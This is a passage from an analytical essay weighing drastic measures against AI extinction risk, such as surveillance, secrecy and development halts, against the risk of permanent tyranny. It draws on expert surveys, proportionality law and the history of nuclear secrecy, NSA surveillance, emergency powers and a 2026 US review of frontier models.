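| 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.900 | Better |
| 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.885 | No difference |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.876 | Worse |
| 0 | 0.880 | 0.870 | Worse |
| −1 | 0.860 | 0.810 | Much worse |

People who agree about both probabilities can therefore disagree about the programme. Someone who thinks friendship, children and music would still make life worth living under a dictatorship might choose 0.5 and support the programme. Someone who agrees with Ord that an unrecoverable dystopia would have little or no value would oppose it.

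The same person could oppose the programme and support a milder measure. If a register of data centres cut the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and raised the chance of tyranny by half a percentage point, it would be worth having for anyone whose v was above −1.

A negative v means that tyranny would be worse than extinction, for example because the regime tortured people on a huge scale. Some writers call the risk of suffering on that scale an s-risk. A forum post, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, points out that preventing extinction can increase some of these risks, because there have to be survivors for anyone to suffer. Survival is therefore not always a success, though this doesn't make extinction desirable.

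Defenders of drastic measures reply that extinction is permanent, whereas a tyranny might fall. If humanity had a million years ahead of it and spent the first thousand under a dictator, it would lose only 0.1% of its future. If half of the extra tyrannies in the example were temporary, the chance of permanent tyranny would rise by 2 points instead of 4, and the programme would be worth adopting even if v were 0.1. This reply depends on having good reasons to think that an AI-assisted regime would fall, and critics of surveillance disagree most about whether it would.

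The model also treats the two risks as separate, but one can increase the other. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe threats that gradually weaken a society's ability to respond to them. In their example, organised criminals take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. A secretive regime could similarly silence the engineers who might have noticed a dangerous AI. If that cut the programme's reduction in extinction risk from 3 points to 2, the programme would break even only at v = 0.5.

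### Why slowing down isn't free

People who want to slow AI development often say that humanity has time to wait. A ten-year delay would give up one part in 100,000 of a million-year future, which is a tiny loss for a real reduction in the risk of extinction.

The blog post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* objects that this accounts for the delay but not for the means of enforcing it. Whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would have enormous influence, and might use it to stay in power forever. The author considers this especially dangerous while democracies are already weakening, and thinks the resulting future could be worse than extinction. The author fears that supporters of a halt are increasing the danger to humanity, even though they may believe they are reducing it.

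The author also rejects a common comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can follow it to the power station and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because people use them for many lawful purposes. The author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to detect dangerous uses without intruding on the others, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

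That is a stronger objection to policing everything people do with chips than to limiting very large training runs. If engineers can make Shavit's hash-based check work at scale, an inspector could confirm the size of a run without reading anyone's messages. The author accepts some milder controls, such as export limits and rules that make sellers check who their customers are. The post estimates neither risk and gives only the author's opinion that severe controls would probably be much more dangerous than what they prevented.

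Supporters of a halt can also argue that the chance of tyranny without any controls may be well above the 2% in the example, because an unrestrained race might let the winner seize power. If it were 5%, and enforcing a halt raised it to 6%, the loss at v = 0.1 would be 0.9 points, well below the 3-point gain. If the halt prevented more coups than it enabled, there would be no trade-off between the two risks.

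### How uncertain the estimates are

Nobody knows either probability nearly as precisely as in the example. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Yet when the question specified losing control of AI as the cause, just over half of those asked answered at least 10%, even though that is only one route to the same outcome. The wording apparently changed the answers a great deal.

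The choice of respondents matters at least as much. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question before the event. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most researchers.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18%, from 1,489 answers, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized an earlier survey.

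Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by the word. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance at roughly 3% for the whole century.

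Estimates of the risk of permanent tyranny are scarcer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. They gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

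This figure isn't an estimate of t, because a result could count as catastrophic if it involved authoritarian lock-in, more than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might belong with disasters that kill 100 million people. The surveys of researchers have a similar problem. Some respondents may have counted a permanent human dictatorship as "disempowerment", and anyone who used their answers to estimate e would then count the same future again under t.

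The decision also depends on how much a particular measure would change each risk, and none of these surveys covered secret laboratories or mass surveillance. Saeri and colleagues came closest by comparing futures with and without new precautions. Without them, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while with them only five had more than 10%, including the centralisation of power.

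A precise calculation can also mislead because it gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). Suppose that engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance that anybody could permanently abuse their surveillance system. If there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times their estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

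The same correction applies to confident predictions of doom. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk falls to about 80%. That would still be terrifying, so the correction doesn't justify ignoring the danger, but it does make it harder to claim that nothing else could matter.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

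Even with reliable numbers, we would have reasons not to decide by calculation alone. One is a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying. But if you multiply the promised happiness by even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth, the result outweighs the loss of your wallet, so if you went by the calculation alone, you would hand it over.

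Bostrom's calculation with 10^54 people has the same structure. An official could use it to justify almost any intrusion by claiming that it lowered the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point. An opponent could reply that the intrusion also raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two billionths. Neither could test these estimates, so the result would depend on whose estimate was used.

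Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution to this problem, but they suggest that researchers set a threshold of plausibility and give little attention to dangers below it. Defenders of action on AI answer that a danger many researchers consider 5% or 10% likely is nothing like a wizard's promise. This is a good answer for AI risk in general, but each measure needs its own defence. Even if the chance of extinction is 10%, the chance that reading one more group's emails will prevent it could be tiny.

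### Rights, necessity and proportionality

People alive now hardly count in the sum. Cremer and Kemp cite a cautious estimate that 10^16 people could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. If a measure ruined the lives of all eight billion people alive today, the loss would be less than 0.0001% of that future. Watching everyone for twenty years would therefore barely affect the total.

Many people think this gets morality wrong. If innocent people have a right not to be imprisoned or constantly watched, a government can't cancel that right just by showing that a larger number of people would benefit. But few defenders of rights think rights are absolute. Governments quarantine people who carry dangerous diseases. They also have a duty to protect life, and a government that let everyone die to preserve their privacy would have failed to protect their rights too.

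The law has ways of dealing with such conflicts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may never suspend certain others, such as the right not to be tortured. Courts in many countries also apply a test of proportionality, which a measure passes only if it meets four conditions:

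1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It is likely to help achieve that aim.
3. No less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. The benefit is large enough to justify the harm to people's rights.

Preventing extinction meets the first condition, and people who argue that the stakes justify everything tend not to consider the others. Suppose a government wanted to record all private conversations to find secret training runs. As long as such runs need thousands of chips, officials could look for them through electricity use and chip sales instead, so the recording would fail the third condition. If dangerous training became possible on a home computer, the recording might meet that condition, and a court would then have to decide whether the benefit justified watching everyone.

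Some drastic measures might not reduce the risk they are meant to reduce. Cremer and Kemp write that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when they are already coping badly. Still, it is a reason to ask for evidence that a drastic measure works before counting its benefits.

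Proportionality can also protect research. *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), a blog post, endorses a call for policies that don't block the research needed to understand uncertain risks. A ban on AI research could make it harder to find out whether the ban was necessary, although a narrower ban might allow safety research.

Judges applying these conditions must still estimate probabilities, because they have to decide whether a measure is likely to help. But they must also consider each measure separately and look for alternatives, which a single total for extinction and tyranny does not require.

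### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a political community could violate the rights of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. For Walzer, the danger had to be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, and the community had to have no other way to defend itself.

Walzer's main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible early in the Second World War, when Britain had no other effective way to attack Germany and a Nazi victory seemed close. But the bombing continued long after that danger had passed, and most of the civilians it killed died in those later years. He also thought that leaders who break such a rule remain guilty of breaking it, even if they had to.

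Extinction is clearly an extraordinary danger, but it is much less clear that it is imminent, because some experts expect superintelligence within a few years and others not for decades. Bostrom might want to build a worldwide monitoring system before anyone has invented a black ball, and such a system would almost by definition fail Walzer's condition that the danger be imminent. It would also be hard to say when the emergency had ended. The danger would last as long as people knew how to build advanced AI, so an exception meant for a crisis could become the normal way of governing.

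Defenders can reply that imminence matters only because waiting usually gives people time to find a better solution. With AI, waiting could remove the last chance to act, because a dangerous model's weights might spread in the meantime. It would be odd to forbid a government to act until acting was useless. But this reply works only if the government can show that the last chance to act is about to disappear, and most decisions about AI have no visible deadline.

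Walzer's example also complicates using his argument to defend surveillance, because the danger he thought might justify killing innocent people was conquest by a tyranny. Someone who feared that a surveillance system would lead to permanent dictatorship could therefore also claim a supreme emergency to justify sabotaging the system.

### Who makes the estimates

Cremer and Kemp worry more about who chooses the numbers than about the formula. They argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group has shaped the study of existential risk, with funding from technology billionaires. Much of the field's best-known work takes what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which assumes that a good future means advanced technology, vast numbers of people and, eventually, beings superior to humans.

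These assumptions can change the answer. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much further technological progress. Someone who accepted that definition would give a permanent ban on advanced AI a very low value, while someone who cared more about freedom and equality might give the same future a value close to 1. The model is therefore not neutral, because choosing a value for v requires deciding what makes a future good.

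Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies should discuss which risks are acceptable, and that ordinary people should approve any policies that follow. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements than small groups of experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept sacrificing a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's distant prospects.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an older paper on physics experiments, similarly objects to letting the people in charge of an experiment choose the scientists who decide what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. An AI project that chose its own safety experts would have the same conflict of interest.

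Social pressure can also affect the estimates. In a forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their critique, and that some people worried about losing funding. This is only her account. But if researchers hesitate to criticise the field's assumptions in public, criticising them will probably be harder inside a secret laboratory.

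Defenders reply that people can oppose extinction without believing in a techno-utopia, because the deaths of eight billion people are bad enough on any ordinary view. That is a fair point about extinction, and Cremer and Kemp largely agree with it, but it doesn't settle how much freedom people should give up to reduce the risk. Democracy doesn't guarantee protection against harsh measures either, since frightened voters may demand them, as Bostrom expected they would if a few cities were destroyed.

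### Estimates that nobody else can check

Secrecy makes every problem with these numbers worse. Suppose only the managers of a surveillance programme have seen the evidence for it. In the earlier example, with v at 0.1, the programme would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by 4 points. If its managers put the rise at 3 points, the estimated harm would fall to 2.7 and the programme would appear worthwhile. They could make this error without lying, because people easily persuade themselves that they can be trusted with power, and 1 point is tiny compared with the disagreements among experts.

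Outsiders should give less weight to a warning based on secret evidence, because an agency may raise more false alarms when nobody can check its claims. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance of a grave threat, and the agency would announce a real threat 90% of the time. If outside experts could check the evidence, the agency might raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there was no threat, and an announcement should raise the outsiders' estimate to 69%. If nobody could check and the agency raised false alarms 60% of the time, the same announcement should raise it only to 27%. Secrecy would therefore make even an honest agency's real warning less convincing, because the public couldn't tell the agency from a dishonest one.

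Defenders answer that some evidence has to remain secret. Publishing proof that a model can design a lethal virus might show others how to make it, and revealing how a spy learned of a foreign project could get the spy killed. They add that AI companies and investors have their own reasons to play down the danger, and that refusing to act until the evidence is public could end in extinction if the secret warning was true. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also defends acting under uncertainty, arguing that although it is hard to predict what a technology will do, people can often still be fairly confident about which choice is safer.

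These are good reasons to keep certain details from the public, but not from everybody outside the programme. Judges, opposition politicians and independent scientists with security clearances could examine the evidence, as long as the programme's managers didn't choose them and couldn't dismiss them. Much of what people need to estimate the risk of tyranny wouldn't help anyone build a virus. A government could publish how many people it was watching, what powers it had used and how many of its alarms had been false.

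## Whether emergency secrecy and surveillance have been rolled back in the past

The risk that an emergency measure leads to tyranny depends partly on whether governments give up such powers afterwards. Earlier uses of secrecy and surveillance against dangers that seemed to threaten whole nations provide some evidence. The relevant questions in each case are whether the measure worked, whether officials abused it and whether it ended. A power that lasted for decades without doing any good is a stronger warning than one that lasted because it was useful.

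### How nuclear secrecy began

Scientists kept nuclear secrets before the government did. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy in the United States, traces the practice to physicists such as Szilard who feared a German bomb. In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues not to publish evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments. By 1940 American journals were sending papers on fission to a committee that could ask the authors to delay publication.

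In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported such work, so the letter probably wasn't decisive.

This voluntary secrecy kept Fermi's graphite result from Germany and did the scientists little harm beyond delaying credit for their work. The Manhattan Project replaced it with much stricter controls. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to tell each worker only what the job required. Army security officers followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and listened to his phone calls.

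Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. By his estimate, perfect security would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years.

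### From a wartime rule to a permanent one

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the materials for them and the use of those materials to generate power. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials decide to release it.

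Officials sometimes used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. A 1947 memo told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story came out only in the 1990s, after a newspaper reporter identified some of the patients and after Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, opened the files.

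Secrecy also gave officials a way to remove a critic. Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance. At his 1954 hearing, his lawyers couldn't see some of the documents used against him. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to the commission.

The three-member panel thought Oppenheimer loyal, but two of its members recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted four to one against him, citing his character and associations. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. He had committed a real security lapse by lying to investigators about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, but the commission had known about it for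 years and had cleared him in 1947.

The law's hardest test came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no clearance and had worked from interviews and public sources. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He wrote that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to thermonuclear annihilation, in which case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot".

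Judge Warren weighed a sure loss of liberty against a small chance of catastrophe, much as people do when they defend drastic measures against AI. But the information was less secret than the government's case implied. A researcher found a report with important details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. The government dropped the case after six months, when a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* ran the article that November, and there is no sign that it helped any country build a hydrogen bomb.

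The government did relax some nuclear secrecy. In the 1950s it released much of what it knew about reactors so that companies could build power stations. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary later disclosed more than 200 nuclear tests that earlier administrations had never announced. But in 1998 Congress, worried that officials were releasing nuclear secrets by accident, ordered new checks of old records. The born-secret rule is still law 80 years after the emergency that led to it.

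### Whether the bomb enlarged the presidency

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the secrecy and unchecked command that grew up around the atomic bomb later spread to covert operations and undeclared wars. The Manhattan Project had shown that a president could spend about $2 billion on a programme that most of Congress knew nothing about. After the war, presidents kept sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

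Presidents still have that authority over nuclear weapons, and the need to respond within minutes makes it hard to share. But Wills blames the bomb for too much in the rest of his argument. Before nuclear weapons existed, Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, and in 1942 Franklin Roosevelt ordered the removal that led to the internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. The Cold War would probably have produced large spy agencies even without the bomb.

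Congress also took some power back. After investigations in the 1970s revealed that the FBI and CIA had spied on political activists, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The act required the government to get approval from a new secret court for most national-security wiretaps inside the United States.

### Whether nuclear secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb

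Defenders of nuclear secrecy can point out that the bomb spread much more slowly than experts feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine.

Keeping bomb designs secret probably explains little of this. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within about three years, but they didn't have the plutonium to build it. Many countries that could have made plutonium, such as Sweden and West Germany, decided not to build a bomb, for reasons that included treaties, American protection and opposition at home.

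Secrets about producing bomb material mattered more. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the uranium-enrichment industry, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan built a bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. All four countries would probably have needed longer without the stolen designs. The nuclear case therefore supports guarding a few things that are very hard to reproduce much more than it supports keeping a whole field of knowledge secret.

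### Phone records after 11 September 2001

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what anybody said. From 2006 the FISA court approved this collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed six weeks after the attacks. The public got proof of the programme only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists.

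Officials defended the NSA by claiming that its surveillance had helped stop more than 50 plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency whose members could read classified files, examined the phone programme and reported in January 2014. It couldn't identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members wrote dissents. They thought the records could also help investigators rule out suspects and decide which leads to follow.

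*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a report by the Washington think tank New America, tested the same claim using public records. It examined what started the investigations of 225 people whom US prosecutors had charged with terrorism since the attacks. Bulk phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people. Most of the investigations began with informants, tips from the public or targeted intelligence work.

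The government's main example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials said the database let them act faster than ordinary methods would have. But New America found that after the NSA linked Moalin's number to one in Somalia, the FBI waited two months to tap his phone.

A reviewer for the national-security site Lawfare called the count "fatally flawed", and it does have gaps. The researchers couldn't tell what had started 28% of the investigations, and agencies have reasons to keep secret methods out of court records. A study of American prosecutions would also miss plots that the NSA helped to stop abroad. The board reached much the same conclusion about phone records, and its finding is stronger evidence because its members saw classified files.

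The NSA also broke the programme's rules. In 2009 the FISA court learned that the agency had been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. The oversight board concluded that the whole programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed, according to the law firm Hunton.

A year after the report, the board still listed its main recommendation as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). Congress passed the USA Freedom Act that June, when Section 215 was due to expire and a federal appeals court had just ruled the programme unlawful. The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to get those connected to a particular suspect.

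Even under this narrower system, the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016 from orders that covered only 42 targets. The agency found technical errors in the data, deleted years of records in 2018 and stopped using the system soon afterwards. Section 215 expired in March 2020. The measure had done little good and had broken the law, but it ended only after 18 years and an illegal leak.

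### Surveillance that outlasted its law

Section 702 of FISA is a better example for defenders of surveillance. Congress passed it in 2008, after newspapers revealed a secret wiretapping programme that Bush had authorised in 2001. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. In July 2014 the same board that had found little use for phone records judged the Section 702 programme valuable. New America found that the programme played a role in 4.4% of the terrorism cases it reviewed. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

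When a foreign target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the database too, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts that a court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion. The FBI had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

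Compliance has improved since then. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of searches in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, but he couldn't conclude that the problems were entirely in the past. In March 2026 the FISA court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval. The law required the government to publish that ruling or a summary by 13 September, and two Democratic senators complained in late October that it still hadn't done so.

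Section 702 had an expiry date, and on 12 June 2026 it expired. The day before, the House had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The surveillance carried on. The court approves the programme for a year at a time, and Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that existing orders stay in effect until they run out. The current ones last until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

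The expiry date still gave Congress some influence. The three officials responsible for intelligence and law enforcement had to write to Congress and ask it to restore the law, and opponents could demand a warrant rule in return. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-November members were still arguing about whether to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. That would let it pass without a separate vote on warrants. An expiry date therefore protects less than it appears to if old orders can stay in force after the law lapses, or if legislators can renew the law inside a bill they feel obliged to pass.

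### States of emergency and democratic decline

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, the political scientists Lührmann and Rooney (2019) tried to measure how often emergency powers do lasting damage, which single cases can't show. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, combining records of declared emergencies with democracy ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which surveys more than 3,000 experts. In 54 cases, the ratings showed a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down.

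Democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency, after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. These are relative increases, so if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%.

Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) gives the example of Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and ruled by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

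Turkey also shows why it is hard to separate cause from effect. The coup attempt could have damaged democracy even without the decrees, and Erdoğan had been weakening his opponents for years. Suppose that fragile democracies have a 6% chance of decline each year and healthy ones a 1% chance, whether or not anybody declares an emergency. If half of all emergency years happen in fragile democracies but only a fifth of other years do, the risk will be 3.5% in emergency years and 2% in the rest, which is 75% higher even though the emergencies did no harm.

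Lührmann and Rooney's statistical controls should remove some of this effect, but they can't account for everything that makes a democracy fragile. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of serious illness and also make it worse. That seems a fair reading of their result.

Studies of how well emergency powers work aren't encouraging. In *This time is different?*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) summarise their earlier finding that countries which declared an emergency after a terrorist attack suffered more repression and more attacks afterwards. This doesn't establish that the declarations caused the attacks, because governments may be most likely to declare emergencies when they expect further attacks.

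Counting declarations also misses leaders who use emergency powers without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees during the Covid-19 pandemic but never declared a state of emergency. A comparison by the Israel Democracy Institute describes what amounted to undeclared rule by decree in India. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law-review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics. If so, the agencies and databases that a government builds in a crisis may matter more than whether it legally declares an emergency.

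### Emergency powers during the pandemic

The pandemic let researchers compare many governments that faced a similar danger at the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political incentives explained much of the difference between governments that declared one and those that did not. These incentives included how easily the constitution let a government declare an emergency and how much power it would gain by doing so.

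V-Dem tracked seven kinds of violation in 144 countries, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature and emergency measures with no end date. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) combined them into an index from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.35 or more as a major violation. Over the first year, the numbers changed as follows:

| Violations of democratic standards | Countries, second quarter of 2020 | Countries, second quarter of 2021 |
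|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The number of countries with no violations doubled and the number with major ones nearly halved, but the average score fell only from 0.24 to 0.18 and stayed high in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. At some point in the 15 months, 98 of the 144 governments placed major limits on the media, which are hard to justify as a way to stop a virus. The index does not measure whether governments' restrictions saved lives.

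Courts made a difference where leaders obeyed them. Lesotho's prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020. The High Court ruled this illegal a month later, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Malawi's courts stopped a lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests. He defied the rulings and, in May 2021, had the judges removed.

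During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without setting a new date.

### Powers that did lapse

Some emergency powers have ended quickly. During the Second World War the US Office of Censorship read overseas mail and asked newspapers not to print military secrets, including anything about atomic research. The office stopped work within a day of Japan's surrender. In 2022 the Canadian government used its Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa, and gave up the powers after nine days.

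Other emergency powers ended only because people resisted them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the war. By then, dozens of government agencies were using the records. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticised the police for demanding a wartime card in peacetime, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi jailed more than 100,000 people during the emergency she declared in 1975. She called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and the voters removed her.

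An emergency can also formally end while some of its powers survive. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and lifted it two years later, but only after parliament had written weaker versions of several police powers into ordinary law. In the United States, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely do, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

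The Office of Censorship and the Atomic Energy Act both grew out of World War II. Mail censorship ended because everyone could see that the war was over. Nuclear secrecy continued because the weapons were still dangerous, and most of the officials who could judge when it was safe to relax it were the ones keeping the secrets. AI is much more like the nuclear case, since no clear event would show that dangerous models were no longer possible.

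### What carries over to AI

Bulk collection of phone records went on for more than 12 years before outsiders with access to the files checked whether it worked. A government that monitored AI researchers could make the same mistake. An independent review of results from the start would cost little compared with the programme. It would also help to have powers renewed by people who don't use them. Opponents of Section 702 could at least bargain when the legislature renewed it, whereas presidents have renewed the Iran emergency by themselves for decades.

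The nuclear comparison is less useful for judging what secrecy can achieve. Stolen model weights are a finished product, whereas a bomb design is useless without plutonium. Guarding weights could therefore improve safety more than guarding bomb designs did. Training methods are more like bomb designs, because capable people elsewhere can work them out.

Many of these powers outlasted their emergencies, but none produced authoritarian lock-in in a democracy. The United States has had born-secret information since 1946 and has changed its governing party many times since. Emergency powers have helped destroy democracies, most disastrously in Germany, where the Nazis used a decree of February 1933 to jail their opponents, though even that regime fell. The historical evidence suggests that emergency powers often persist and are sometimes abused, but it does not show that they usually lead to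 tyranny, let alone permanent tyranny.

Many of the people who ended or limited emergency secrecy and surveillance in the past were people the system depended on. Snowden worked for the NSA. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, but they couldn't save the government once soldiers and police were unwilling to fire on the crowds. No government has yet been able to replace its analysts, police and soldiers with AI that never leaks a document or refuses an order. Past emergencies are therefore a reasonable guide to a chip register that human inspectors run and courts can review, but a much weaker guide to a surveillance system that could enforce its ruler's orders without human help.

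## What the secret United States review of AI models shows

Since June 2026 the US government has been reviewing some frontier AI models before release, under rules it refuses to publish. The scheme is a real example of a state deciding in secret which AI models are too dangerous to release. However, it is far smaller than the Manhattan Project or the NSA's collection of phone records, and too new to show whether officials will ever give it up.

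### What the order set up

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It followed Anthropic's April announcement about Claude Mythos's hacking abilities. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

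Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials such as the national cyber director. Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

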